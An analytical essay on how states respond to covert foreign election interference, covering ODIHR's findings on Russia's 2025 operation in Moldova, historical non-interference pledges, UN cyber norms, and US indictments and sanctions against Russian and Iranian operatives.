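The main account of the second vote is ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026), the final report of a mission that fielded 391 observers on election day, together with three parliamentary delegations. The governing pro-European party, PAS, won 55 of the 101 seats with 50.2% of valid votes. Observers assessed voting positively in 99% of the 1,314 polling stations they observed, and almost all of the mission's concerns were about events outside the polling stations.

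Money was the most serious problem. Moldovan authorities identified a vote-buying network run by Şor's associates. It used cryptocurrency and electronic cards connected to accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian bank with ties to the defence sector. Police reported schemes involving more than 138,000 accounts and transactions since the 2024 votes. Organisers coordinated voters through dozens of groups on Telegram, which the observers' guidelines do not cover.

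The mission's own monitors counted 644 posts by PAS in favour of the EU and 181 against Russia. They also saw a far larger unofficial campaign, much of it apparently run through networks of new accounts, with AI-generated videos and automated comments. Most of the deceptive material attacked PAS, the EU or NATO. The mission relied on others for figures on this campaign. Civic groups reported more than 12,500 suspicious posts, accounts and networks to the platforms, which acted on fewer than half, and TikTok announced that it had removed more than 100,000 fake accounts. State agencies sent platforms about 1,000 removal requests, most of them without result.

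Some of the operation targeted the running of the election, so it was interference as well as influence. The prime minister reported more than 1,000 cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure in 2025. On election day, an attack forced officials to block a web-hosting platform, which took about 4,000 sites offline. Bomb threats temporarily halted voting at some polling stations for residents of Transnistria, a breakaway region under Russian influence. Polling stations in Belgium, Italy, Spain, Romania and the United States also received bomb threats.

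ODIHR reported that the authorities and investigative journalists had credibly traced the vote-buying and disinformation network to Russia, though it did not conduct its own investigation of the source. Its endorsement carries weight because it also criticised the Moldovan government in the same report.

### Who has to act on the report

ODIHR addressed all 19 of its recommendations to Moldova and none to Russia. It advised the Moldovan authorities to improve police coordination, publish their requests to platforms, strengthen cybersecurity and correct various faults in election law.

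Russia belongs to the OSCE, and two of ODIHR's 30 long-term observers in Moldova were Russian. (On the advice of its own intelligence service, Moldova refused accreditation to 16 other observers whom Russia had nominated.) But the promises that member states made in Copenhagen in 1990 concern how each state runs its own elections. In 1999 they also promised to follow up ODIHR's recommendations promptly, which in practice falls to the country that held the vote. In spring 2026 ODIHR sent experts to Chișinău, Moldova's capital, to discuss the recommendations from the last three votes.

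Moldova, the host state, has acted on some of the observers' recommendations. ODIHR's *Moldova 2024 presidential election and constitutional referendum* summarises a report with 25 recommendations, and by February 2026 ODIHR judged that Moldova had carried out three of them fully, two mostly and seven partially. Moldova wants to join the EU, which gives it a strong reason to comply apart from any regard for the norm. No similar list exists for Russia, so nobody can record whether it has complied.

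Naming a foreign government might still hurt it by helping others justify penalties. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned a presenter at MD24, an online channel that Şor had created, for manipulating information, but that decision came months before ODIHR's report and rested on the EU's own sanctions law. Russia was also fighting a war in Ukraine and already under heavy Western sanctions, so it had little standing left to lose with the governments most likely to read the report. A state that valued its reputation with them might react differently.

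### Whether the second operation was smaller

Nothing in the observers' reports suggests that Russia did less in 2025 than in 2024, but it is harder to establish whether it did more. The OSCE's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2025), issued the day after the vote, referred to "increased illicit funding", but ODIHR's final report dropped the word "increased". ODIHR still called the attacks unprecedented, but it had also used that word for the scale of vote buying in 2024.

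The number of voters who registered in advance to vote in Russia rose from 1,125 before the 2024 presidential election to about 13,000 in 2025. Moldova's election commission and others suspected that organisers had collected personal data through vote-buying apps and used it to register people. Officials found 68 voters missing from their local lists because someone had registered them to vote abroad, mostly in Russia, although some had never lived abroad. The people behind the registrations may have wanted to support demands for more polling stations in Russia, so the increase is evidence of one tactic and not of the size of the whole operation.

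The police figures are less useful because the 138,000 accounts and transactions cover the whole period since the 2024 votes, with no separate total for each election. They may also partly reflect Moldova's much closer policing of vote buying in 2025. On the available evidence, the operation had the same aim and was at least comparable in scale, and the observers' criticism had no visible effect on it.

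### Arrests, party bans and blocked websites

Criminal law did make the operation riskier for the people who carried it out inside Moldova. Between mid-July and mid-October 2025, Moldovan agencies carried out 848 searches, detained 122 people and opened 20 criminal cases. A law of June 2025 had widened the definition of electoral corruption and raised the penalties. Many of the people ODIHR's mission interviewed thought the policing worked, and its long-term observers found that people widely saw the new penalties as a strong deterrent. These are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern Moldovans whom the police could arrest, which they could not do to Şor or any organisers in Russia.

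Observers may have contributed indirectly. The June law followed some of ODIHR's advice, including on coordinating the fight against vote buying. But the governing party submitted the first draft on 17 December 2024, shortly after a Constitutional Court ruling on that year's votes and three months before ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025) appeared. The observers' preliminary criticism was already public by then, but Moldova's own investigations are a more likely cause of the law. ODIHR's clearest influence was on the details, as parliament added some protections for parties in response to its legal opinion.

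ODIHR also criticised how Moldova defended itself. Two days before the vote, the election commission struck one party's candidates off an opposition bloc's list and cancelled another party's registration. The courts rejected the second party's final appeal on election day, a few hours before the polls closed. ODIHR concluded that such late decisions limited the parties' right to an effective remedy and were at odds with international standards. In the first party's case, the Supreme Court relied on an intelligence report that the party had received about €1.2 million from Şor's organisation, and held that a temporary ban required only plausible evidence, not proof beyond doubt.

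Website blocking was similarly opaque. The intelligence service ordered more than 85 sites blocked in the first nine months of 2025, 22 of them on the day before the vote, without publishing its decisions. ODIHR recommended that only a judicial authority be able to order blocks, under clear legal criteria, and that the state publish every decision.

Moldova also opened 12 polling stations for voters from Transnistria, down from 30 in 2024, and supplied 23,500 ballots instead of 90,000. Officials cited past turnout and security as reasons for the cuts. 12,274 people from the region voted, so there were enough ballots overall, although two stations ran out. Longer journeys may have kept others at home, so the low turnout does not prove that the cuts were harmless.

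These criticisms show that the norm still applied to Moldova while the country was under attack. Its government had to defend each restriction to observers whose approval it wanted. Some opposition politicians complained that officials were using the threat of Russian meddling against legitimate opponents, and independent observers were one of the few outside checks on such abuse.

### Romania's annulled election

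On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in response to a suspected foreign campaign. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, had unexpectedly finished first after a surge on TikTok, and declassified intelligence documents described coordinated accounts and undeclared payments in his favour. ODIHR's *Romania, Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025) covers the new vote. The ruling could take effect without any foreign government's agreement because Romanian institutions had to obey it. It deprived whoever ran the campaign of the result but did not show that they had stopped, and the published documents contained little direct proof of who they were. It also discarded more than nine million votes, which harmed Romanian voters far more than a critical report would have.

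## Promises between governments not to interfere

Governments have also made written promises to stay out of each other's politics. These apply more directly to covert campaigns than a code for election observers does, because the governments making them are the ones that would run the campaigns. The clearest early example between Washington and Moscow dates from 1933, and Russian diplomats still cite it as a model.

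### The Roosevelt–Litvinov letters

The United States withheld recognition from the Soviet government for 16 years, partly because Moscow hosted the Communist International, or Comintern, which directed Communist parties abroad. President Franklin Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, ended the dispute by exchanging letters on 16 November 1933. In the White House letters (1933), Litvinov declared that his government's "fixed policy" would be not to interfere in American internal affairs. It would commit no act, "overt or covert", liable to injure the country's order or security, and would spread no propaganda aimed at changing its political or social order by force. It would also restrain any organisation it controlled or paid. Roosevelt made the same pledge, within the limits of the Constitution and US law.

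One paragraph went further and committed Moscow not to allow any group on Soviet soil that sought to overthrow the American order, whoever controlled it. Britain had already seen why such a clause was needed. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German legal survey, recounts that Russia promised in a 1921 trade agreement to stop hostile propaganda against the British Empire. Within six months, Britain protested about speeches at a Comintern congress. Litvinov replied that the Comintern was no more a Russian government body than the rival Second International was a Belgian one, even though the latter had its seat in Brussels and a Belgian minister on its executive. The British answered that Lenin and Trotsky sat on the Comintern's executive and that the Russian government kept it supplied.

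The tighter American wording made no visible difference. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, an August 1934 telegram, lists five breaches. The first was in December 1933, within weeks of the letters, when the Comintern's executive met in Moscow with American Communists present and adopted a programme binding on their party. In the summer of 1935 the Comintern held a world congress in Moscow, where the American delegate Earl Browder boasted of his party's leading part in a general strike in San Francisco.

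Washington protested on 25 August and warned of "the most serious consequences". Bullitt (1935), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*, reported that before reading the note, the deputy foreign commissar, Nikolai Krestinsky, promised to reject any protest about the congress. In its formal reply two days later, Moscow did not dispute that the congress had met, but it denied having accepted obligations "of any kind" regarding the Comintern. In the same reply, quoted in *Concerning a Russian Pledge* (1935), it endorsed "strict mutual non-interference" as essential to friendly relations. Secretary of State Cordell Hull pointed out that the pledge plainly covered the Comintern and that the Soviet government had absolute power over groups on its territory.

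No serious consequences followed. The Press Association's *Russian Reds* reported at the time that Washington did not currently intend to break off relations, and Time noted that Moscow soon welcomed a congress of young Communists, including an American leader. *Concerning a Russian Pledge* predicted that both governments would avoid arbitration, because the Americans might doubt that a ruling could restrain the Comintern and the Soviets would not want a tribunal to examine their relationship with it.

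No one can know how much the Comintern would have done in America without the letters. But the Soviet government let a public congress in Moscow go ahead, though this was the easiest activity to cancel, so its conduct counts as unchanged. A new US law on foreign-controlled organisations later had slightly more effect. The American party formally left the Comintern in 1940 to avoid registering under the law, though its loyalties did not change.

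### What the modern texts cover

The main modern promises come from the UN's groups of governmental experts, small committees of states that agree their reports by consensus. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, regards the round of talks that ended in 2015 as the most influential. In the *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or support online activity that breaks its international legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure (the systems that provide essential public services). The General Assembly then called by consensus on all member states to be guided by the report, including Iran, which had no seat in the group.

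The 2015 norms do not mention elections. Twenty-five states, again including Russia and China, agreed to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which gives electoral processes as an example of critical infrastructure. However, each state decides which of its systems are critical. A parallel working group, open to every UN member, expressed concern in its *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* about attacks on infrastructure that undermine trust in elections.

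No norm calls for states to refrain from covert persuasion. The 2021 expert report notes "a worrying increase" in states' covert information campaigns, but only in its chapter on threats. Van Niekerk and Ramluckan, in *Towards Norms for State Responsibilities Regarding Online Disinformation and Influence Operations*, argue that most of the 11 norms are general enough to apply anyway, such as the one on cooperating to prevent harmful practices. A government accused of running fake accounts could reject that reading without contradicting anything it had accepted.

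The norm protecting infrastructure covers only conduct that already breaks international law, so it adds no new prohibition. It also concerns damage and impairment, and a hacker who copies a voter register without altering it arguably causes neither. Russian hackers targeted 21 US state or local electoral boards in 2016, a year after Russia accepted the norm. The United States did not designate its election systems as critical infrastructure until January 2017.

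Two 2018 declarations directly address foreign meddling. In one, the Charlevoix Commitment, the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, promised to cooperate against foreign interference in their democracies. They also created the Rapid Response Mechanism, which lets officials share information on threats, including disinformation, and coordinate a response. Russia had lost its G7 seat in 2014, after annexing Crimea. Shull and Hilt's *International Law and Cyber Election Meddling* suggests using the mechanism to impose swift collective punishment on offenders, which would turn a system for sharing information into a coercive one.

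The other is the Paris Call, a French initiative open to governments, companies and civic groups. In Principle 3, signatories promise to strengthen their capacity to prevent foreign actors from undermining elections "through malicious cyber activities". This is a promise about defence and does not commit them to refrain from meddling abroad. In 2019 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a private body of experts, drafted a prohibition on states disrupting the technical infrastructure of elections, but it also does not cover persuasion.

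| Text | Russia, China and Iran | Election infrastructure | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | Russia and China helped to write them; Iran did not block the General Assembly's endorsement | No mention | No |
| UN expert report, 2021 | Russia and China took part; Iran had no seat | An example of critical infrastructure | A threat, with no norm against it |
| G7 Charlevoix Commitment, 2018 | Outside the G7 | Yes | Yes, as something members resist together |
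| Paris Call, Principle 3, 2018 | Did not sign | Yes | Only if it involves malicious cyber activity |

The governments that Western countries most often accuse of covert campaigns have therefore accepted only the texts that do not restrict persuasion. The United States accepted all four texts, though it did not join the Paris Call until 2021.

### Obama's warnings in 2016

In 2016 the US government had no agreed rule against persuasion that it could invoke, so it relied on private threats. In August CIA director John Brennan warned the head of Russia's domestic security service that interference would backfire. President Barack Obama raised it with Vladimir Putin at a summit in China in early September and, by his own account, told him to "cut it out" or face serious consequences. On 7 October US agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for hacking Democratic Party organisations. On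 31 October the White House sent a further warning over a communications link the two countries had built to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

In a February 2020 report on the response, the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee found that after the warnings Russia kept releasing stolen emails, running covert social media campaigns and penetrating state voting infrastructure until election day. WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman on the day of the public accusation. Obama gave a more favourable account in December 2016, saying that officials had seen no further tampering with the election process after he spoke to Putin. The committee's finding on voting infrastructure is hard to reconcile with that, unless "tampering" means only changing votes or registrations.

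The committee also found that the administration had held back for fear of seeming partisan, damaging confidence in the vote or provoking Russia into doing more. The administration imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats only in late December. The episode therefore tested the threat of a penalty before one was imposed, and Russian influence operations continued despite that threat.

European warnings had mixed results in 2017. In the months before the French presidential election, defence minister Jean-Yves Le Drian said France might retaliate against interference by any means, including armed force. Two days before the run-off, somebody posted online nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The head of France's cybersecurity agency found no conclusive evidence against Russia that year, but the French government formally blamed Russian military intelligence in 2025.

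In 2015, hackers whom officials linked to Russia copied 16 gigabytes of emails from the German parliament, but nobody published them before the 2017 election. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that the main German parties had made a "gentlemen's agreement" not to use the stolen material. The agreement may have reduced the value of a leak, but the hackers may equally have wanted the emails only for intelligence.

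### Russia's offers of mutual guarantees

Russia has twice offered to give Washington the promise of non-interference it demanded, if Washington made the same promise. In July 2017, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov brought the State Department a proposal for a mutual non-interference agreement, which it rejected. BuzzFeed News reported that December that US officials doubted they could enforce a ban and objected that it would require them to stop promoting democracy in Russia.

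On 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the US presidential election, Putin again proposed that the two countries exchange guarantees not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, "including electoral processes", as part of a four-point programme on information security. In October John Demers, the US Justice Department's senior national security official, dismissed the programme as "dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda" while announcing charges against Russian military hackers. Russia was running influence operations in the same election.

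Russia's case rests on a broader idea of interference. The Atlantic Council explains that Russia and China treat information as part of a state's sovereign territory, so they may regard an official speech as an intrusion. After Russia's disputed parliamentary election in 2011, Clinton, then secretary of state, said Russians deserved to have their votes counted. Putin said she had given the protesters a "signal" and that they had gone to work with State Department support. On this view, one agreement should cover both American grants to civic groups and Russian fake accounts, and Russia, which denies meddling in 2016, can sign it without conceding anything.

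Washington distinguishes open support from covert deception, with good reason. Van Niekerk and Ramluckan relay a warning that authoritarian governments may welcome international rules on disinformation because the rules help them control information at home. A promise to avoid all interference could also serve a government that wants foreigners to stop criticising its elections.

*From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise that forbids covert election interference but permits open broadcasting and publicly declared funding. Western governments would renounce covert methods first, even if they were not using them, so that the Kremlin could present an agreement as a victory. The compromise would meet the main American objection, but Moscow would have to tolerate foreign funding of civic groups, its main complaint. Neither side could check the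 other's compliance.

Because Washington declined, nobody can know whether Russia would have kept the promise. In December 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, recommended the 1933 letters as a model, but they are a discouraging precedent. The Soviet government got around their broad wording by denying responsibility for an organisation in its own capital, and a government today can do the same with a private troll farm or marketing firm. Still, a signed text would have given critics a specific commitment to cite, which they lack under the UN norms.

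### The US–China pledge on commercial hacking

The best evidence that a promise between governments can reduce covert activity online comes from commercial espionage. On 25 September 2015 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up little by agreeing.

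FireEye, an American security company, published the main figures in June 2016. It had tracked 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. Active intrusions fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and US government action. The United States had put earlier pressure on China by indicting five Chinese military officers in May 2014.

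A threat of sanctions also preceded the pledge. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to sanction foreigners who profited from online theft. In late August, weeks before Xi's state visit, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi therefore had a strong reason to accept some agreement. The pledge may have helped by defining which conduct would bring penalties, and it let him change course without admitting past theft.

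The decline may also have been smaller than it looked. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a move to fewer, more careful hackers would look like restraint. Security researchers later saw such a move, from military units to contractors working for China's Ministry of State Security. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement, although it was carrying out far fewer attacks than before. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from technology companies in association with the ministry.

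Faesen and colleagues think China had less reason to comply once relations soured and a tariff war began. That may explain what happened later, but the US Trade Representative had already reported continuing theft in March 2018, and the government used that finding to justify the tariffs. In 2018 the Atlantic Council still called the ban on commercial hacking perhaps the most clearly established norm of state conduct online, but it credited exposure, indictments and eventually tariffs with establishing the norm.

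The pledge is best judged as one of several causes of a reduction that lasted some years and was followed by partial displacement. Few of the conditions that made this possible apply to election influence. China depended on American trade and had much to lose, while Russia was already under sanctions when it intervened in 2016. Companies also have a motive to look for stolen files and hire investigators, whereas the public targeted by a covert campaign may never notice it.

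### Why vote counts have stayed intact

Restraint about altering votes has lasted longer. There is no evidence that a foreign government has changed votes in a US election, even in 2016, and US intelligence agencies saw no attempt to do so in 2020. Before the November 2026 vote, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats in Congress who had seen a classified assessment, told reporters that Russia was trying to harm their party and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts. They said no country was trying to hack election infrastructure or alter votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

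The restraint does not hold everywhere. Four days before Ukraine's presidential election in May 2014, a pro-Russian hacking group called CyberBerkut deleted key files from the central election commission's computers and disabled its vote-counting system for 20 hours. Officials restored the system from backups, but hackers then planted a false result on the commission's website, naming as winner a far-right candidate who had received under 1% of the vote. Experts caught the false result, but Russian state television broadcast it anyway. The Atlantic Council classifies the attack as directed by the Russian state, and the head of Ukraine's computer emergency team linked the malware to Russian military hackers. The attack came a year before the UN norms, so it did not breach them, but it shows that no general taboo protected vote counts at the time.

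Much of the contrast with the United States comes from how hard American elections are to tamper with. Thousands of local offices run them on different equipment, and most votes leave a paper record that officials can recount. Himes told reporters that nothing suggested "either the capability or the intent" to interfere. If foreign governments lack the capability, there is little restraint to explain. Spreading a rumour that a machine was hacked is also far easier than hacking one, and Himes listed voting machines among the subjects that Russia was using to create distrust.

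Deterrence probably contributes as well. In 2014 Ukraine had just lost Crimea and could do little to punish Moscow, while the United States could do a great deal. Faesen and colleagues report that US Cyber Command shut down a Russian troll farm for several days around the 2018 midterms, and American officials disclosed that they had placed malware in Russia's power grid. Neither measure ended Russian influence operations. If deterrence protects vote counts, Moscow must expect much harsher retaliation for altering them than for influence operations.

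Shared expectations may help make the threat of retaliation credible. Changing another country's vote count breaches the non-intervention rule much more clearly than persuading its voters does, so a government that responded forcefully to vote tampering could expect wider support than one that retaliated over fake accounts. The norm would then work mainly by justifying punishment.

Evidence of a norm would be clearer if a state could easily alter a foreign vote count, had little to fear from doing so, and still refrained. No known case fits. Russia's operation against Moldova, a far weaker country, did not alter the 2025 vote count, but Moldovans vote on paper ballots, so the difficulty of changing the count could also explain that.

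## US indictments of Russian and Iranian operatives, 2018 to 2024

After the improvised warnings of 2016, the United States built a regular procedure for naming and punishing foreign operatives. It combines public criticism, which a government is free to make or withhold, with criminal charges and sanctions. Prosecutors charged staff of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm whose employees had posed as Americans in 2016, and later charged Iranians over the elections of 2020 and 2024. Further elections followed in both cases, giving the operators a chance to hold back.

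### From intelligence assessment to sanctions

Donald Trump signed the main rules, the White House's *Executive Order 13848* (2018), on 12 September 2018. The order covers covert, fraudulent, deceptive or unlawful acts by a foreign government or its agents that are meant to influence a federal election or weaken confidence in it. It therefore allows penalties for covert persuasion through fake accounts, which the UN norms do not cover.

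Within 45 days after a federal election, the Director of National Intelligence must assess whether any foreign government interfered and, if so, how and through whom. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security then have another 45 days to report whether any interference materially affected voting systems or campaigns. After that, the Treasury must impose "all appropriate sanctions", which leaves it much discretion.

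The order also requires the State and Treasury departments to advise the president on whether to impose harsher penalties on the offending country's largest companies, including at least one each in finance, defence, energy, technology and transport. Cutting those companies off from American banks would hurt a government far more than naming its online operatives, but the president can ignore the advice.

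The order does not require officials to tell the public anything, so they can choose whether to name a government. The Justice Department brings charges separately under ordinary criminal law.

| Step | Who acts | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | Director of National Intelligence | Binding on US agencies, with no duty to publish |
| Public statement | Intelligence agencies, the FBI or the White House | Voluntary; it enforces a norm through criticism |
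| Indictment | A grand jury, at prosecutors' request | Binding US criminal law, but a trial normally needs an arrest |
| Sanctions | Treasury Department | Binding on everyone under US jurisdiction, who may not deal with the target |

The steps do not always come in this sequence, and some are slow. Prosecutors indicted the Internet Research Agency seven months before the order existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Election “Emergency” Order Again Yields No Culprits* pointed out that the Treasury listed nobody under the order in its first year. The first sanctions under the order came almost eleven months after the 2018 midterms.

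Public naming, the voluntary step, is also the easiest to drop. In September 2026, Matishak reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026) that the assessment of the 2024 vote, finished in 2025, was still classified. Officials planned no public warnings before that November's midterms, whereas in 2024 agencies had sometimes issued them more than once a week. Yet Trump had just extended the legal basis for the sanctions by another year (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference*, 2026).

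### The Internet Research Agency after its indictment

The US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* announced the first charges in February 2018. The defendants included the Internet Research Agency, its financier Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, and two of his Concord companies. Prosecutors alleged that more than 80 employees worked on the agency's American project in July 2016. They allegedly used stolen identities, hundreds of social media accounts and, to hide their location, servers rented in the United States. The eight counts concerned fraud, identity theft and obstruction of the agencies that enforce disclosure of foreign involvement in US politics, and none relied on an international norm.

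The indictment quotes a message that one defendant wrote in September 2017, after news that investigators were looking into Russian activity on social media. The defendant said that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that colleagues were busy "covering tracks". Operators' own accounts of why they changed their conduct are rare. This one shows that exposure led them to hide their activity better, months before any charge, and gives no sign that they meant to stop.

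The operatives did not stop after the charges either. In March 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the agency, Prigozhin and several employees under an older order on hacking, according to UPI (2019). In October, prosecutors charged the operation's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, and said that the conspiracy "continues to this day", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Russian woman charged for conspiracy to interfere in U.S. elections*. Its proposed budget from January 2016 to June 2018 was more than $35 million, which included work aimed at Russians and other audiences. More than $10 million of that was for the last six months, so planned monthly spending was higher in the first half of 2018, when the indictment was issued, than in the previous two years. Actual spending may have differed, and nobody outside the agency knows how much went on Americans.

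The trolls used the indictment as material. Lawfare (2018) noted that, according to the complaint, the same operation was behind a post calling for the indicted Russians to go to Guantanamo. Around the midterms, the agency dropped its secrecy. CyberScoop reported that in November 2018 the agency announced it was trying to discredit candidates hostile to Russia and released a video in which an employee made similar claims. Public naming works badly as a punishment when the offender wants the publicity. Even a quieter election day online would not have shown that the charges worked, because US Cyber Command also acted against the agency.

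The first sanctions under the new order, in September 2019, targeted Prigozhin's yacht and private planes. US and many foreign ports would risk penalties for serving them, according to AP's *U.S. sanctions Russian's yacht and planes for election meddling* (2019). The sanctions were a real personal burden for Prigozhin, but his business depended mainly on the Russian state.

### Concord goes to court

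Concord Management and Consulting was the only defendant to answer the indictment. It hired an American law firm and contested the charge, which no one accused in an earlier state-linked hacking case had done. In March 2020, weeks before the trial, the Justice Department asked to drop the case, and a judge agreed within hours, Courthouse News reported. The motion argued that Concord had no presence in the United States and "no exposure to meaningful punishment" if convicted (quoted in Jurecic, 2020, *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm*). Prosecutors could also no longer use some evidence because officials had ruled it classified.

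Just Security's *Barr Is Dismantling Charges Filed by Mueller* described the decision to drop the company's charges as political, since Attorney General William Barr had already softened other cases from the same investigation. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Foreign Hackers Have Made It Harder for the U.S. to Prosecute Them*, consider a political motive unlikely because the department kept its charges against Prigozhin and the other individuals. Their reading fits the record better. The company, which could not be imprisoned, had used its rights as a defendant to put American secrets at risk, a danger that a government avoids if it only makes a public accusation.

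### Proxies, freelancers and the agency's end

By 2020 the agency was paying other people to post. In March, Facebook and Twitter removed a network of accounts run from Ghana and Nigeria for people in Russia. The Ghanaian staff worked for what looked like a human rights charity and posted about racism and police violence in the United States. Some did not know who was behind it. In September, after a tip from the FBI, the two companies acted against Peace Data, a supposedly independent left-wing news site. The site had invented editors with computer-generated portraits, and it hired real freelance journalists, some of them American, who believed they were writing for a genuine publication.

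Both methods leave fewer of the traces that had exposed the agency earlier, such as Russian connections and false identities. A Ghanaian employee posts from Ghana, and a freelancer has a real name, a career and fluent English. The 2018 indictment may have shown the agency which traces investigators could follow. The agency most likely changed its methods because platforms and the FBI had detected its earlier operations, which is what US intelligence agencies judged had happened with the African branches. A norm against deception would not explain the switch from fake Americans to freelancers, because the agency deceived the freelancers too.

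The operation also appeared to shrink. Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages linked to Peace Data, compared with the hundreds of accounts that prosecutors described for 2016, though some of the difference may reflect undetected networks. In July 2022, the U.S. Treasury Department (2022) stated that Prigozhin's wider project still had an operating budget of millions of dollars and was paying for troll farms. The Treasury had sanctioned more people and companies around Prigozhin in 2020 and 2021. *Treasury Escalates Sanctions Against the Russian Government's Attempts to Influence U.S. Elections* (2021) lists among them a Russian foundation that had helped with influence operations since at least 2019.

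On 7 November 2022, the day before the US midterms, Prigozhin announced that he and his associates had interfered in American elections, were still doing so and would continue. He had denied it for years, and no court or sanction forced him to admit it. He was then building a public reputation in Russia as the head of the Wagner mercenary group, which he had admitted founding that September, and the boast fitted that image. After years of sanctions, he probably also had little to lose abroad by telling the truth.

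The Russian state closed the agency after its owner, Prigozhin, became a threat at home. In June 2023 he led Wagner in a brief mutiny against the military leadership, and within days his media businesses began shutting down as the authorities blocked their websites. He died in a plane crash that August. Five years of charges and sanctions had made the agency's work more expensive and led it to adopt new methods, but had not stopped it. By the time it closed, other Russian contractors were already running campaigns against Western voters.

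### Iran in 2020 and 2024

In October 2020, registered Democrats in Florida and other states received emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, and threatened them if they did not vote for Trump. About a day later, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the FBI publicly blamed Iran, so voters learned that the threats were foreign while there was still time to ignore them. The FBI also warned an American media company that the same hackers had broken into its systems. The company shut them out before they tried to use that access the day after the election, probably to spread more false claims.

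Punishment took until November 2021, when prosecutors charged two Iranians who worked for a company called Emennet Pasargad, alleging that they had taken data on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website. The Treasury sanctioned the company and six people under Executive Order 13848 on the same day. It had already sanctioned the firm in 2019 in connection with other hacking, but the firm changed its name and carried on, so those sanctions did not keep it out of the 2020 election.

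In 2024 hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into email accounts belonging to the Trump campaign and offered the stolen material to journalists and people linked to the rival campaign. That September, about seven weeks after the campaign disclosed the breach, prosecutors charged three men with offences including wire fraud and support for a terrorist organisation. Charges over Iran's 2020 operation had taken more than a year. Microsoft reported in October 2024 that the group behind the 2020 emails had also been probing election-related websites in several swing states.

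Iran's method had changed from frightening voters to leaking a campaign's files. This is weak evidence that earlier charges had pushed it into other methods, because Russia's 2016 leaks offered an obvious model, and prosecutors alleged that the hackers also wanted to avenge Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States killed on Trump's orders in January 2020. A government with that motive, already under heavy sanctions, had little reason to care about charges against three men who could stay in Iran.

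American newsrooms showed more restraint. According to TechYes, a technology news site, the outlets that first received the stolen files did not report on their contents, though an independent journalist eventually published a dossier on Trump's running mate, JD Vance. No law stopped the outlets from publishing. Their choice reduced the value of the hack, as the German parties' agreement on stolen emails might have done, but it constrained the people Iran hoped to use rather than Iran itself.

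In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) announced a new case in which nine of the defendants had already faced charges in 2018. The university hacking it describes ran from 2013 to at least December 2017, before the first indictment, so the new charges don't show whether the earlier ones deterred anybody.

### Does naming deter?

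Most research on this question concerns hacking, where operators sometimes have to travel. In 2018 prosecutors charged Russian military hackers who had carried equipment abroad to break into networks at close range. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, argued that these men could no longer do that work (Federal Times, *Is the US legal system an effective cyber deterrent*, 2018). Two of the indicted Internet Research Agency defendants had also visited the United States in 2014 to gather information. But trolls can do most of their work from an office in St Petersburg, so travel limits hinder a troll farm much less than a team of travelling hackers.

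Hinck and Maurer examined 24 cases that the Justice Department had brought since 2013 against hackers linked to foreign governments. They found that charges serve purposes besides conviction, such as publicly attributing an attack, answering domestic pressure to act, and helping identify companies for sanctions. Charges occasionally lead to an arrest, as with Su Bin, a Chinese national who stole aerospace secrets. In FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019), John Carlin, a former head of the department's national security division, said that criminal action alone "was never the strategy".

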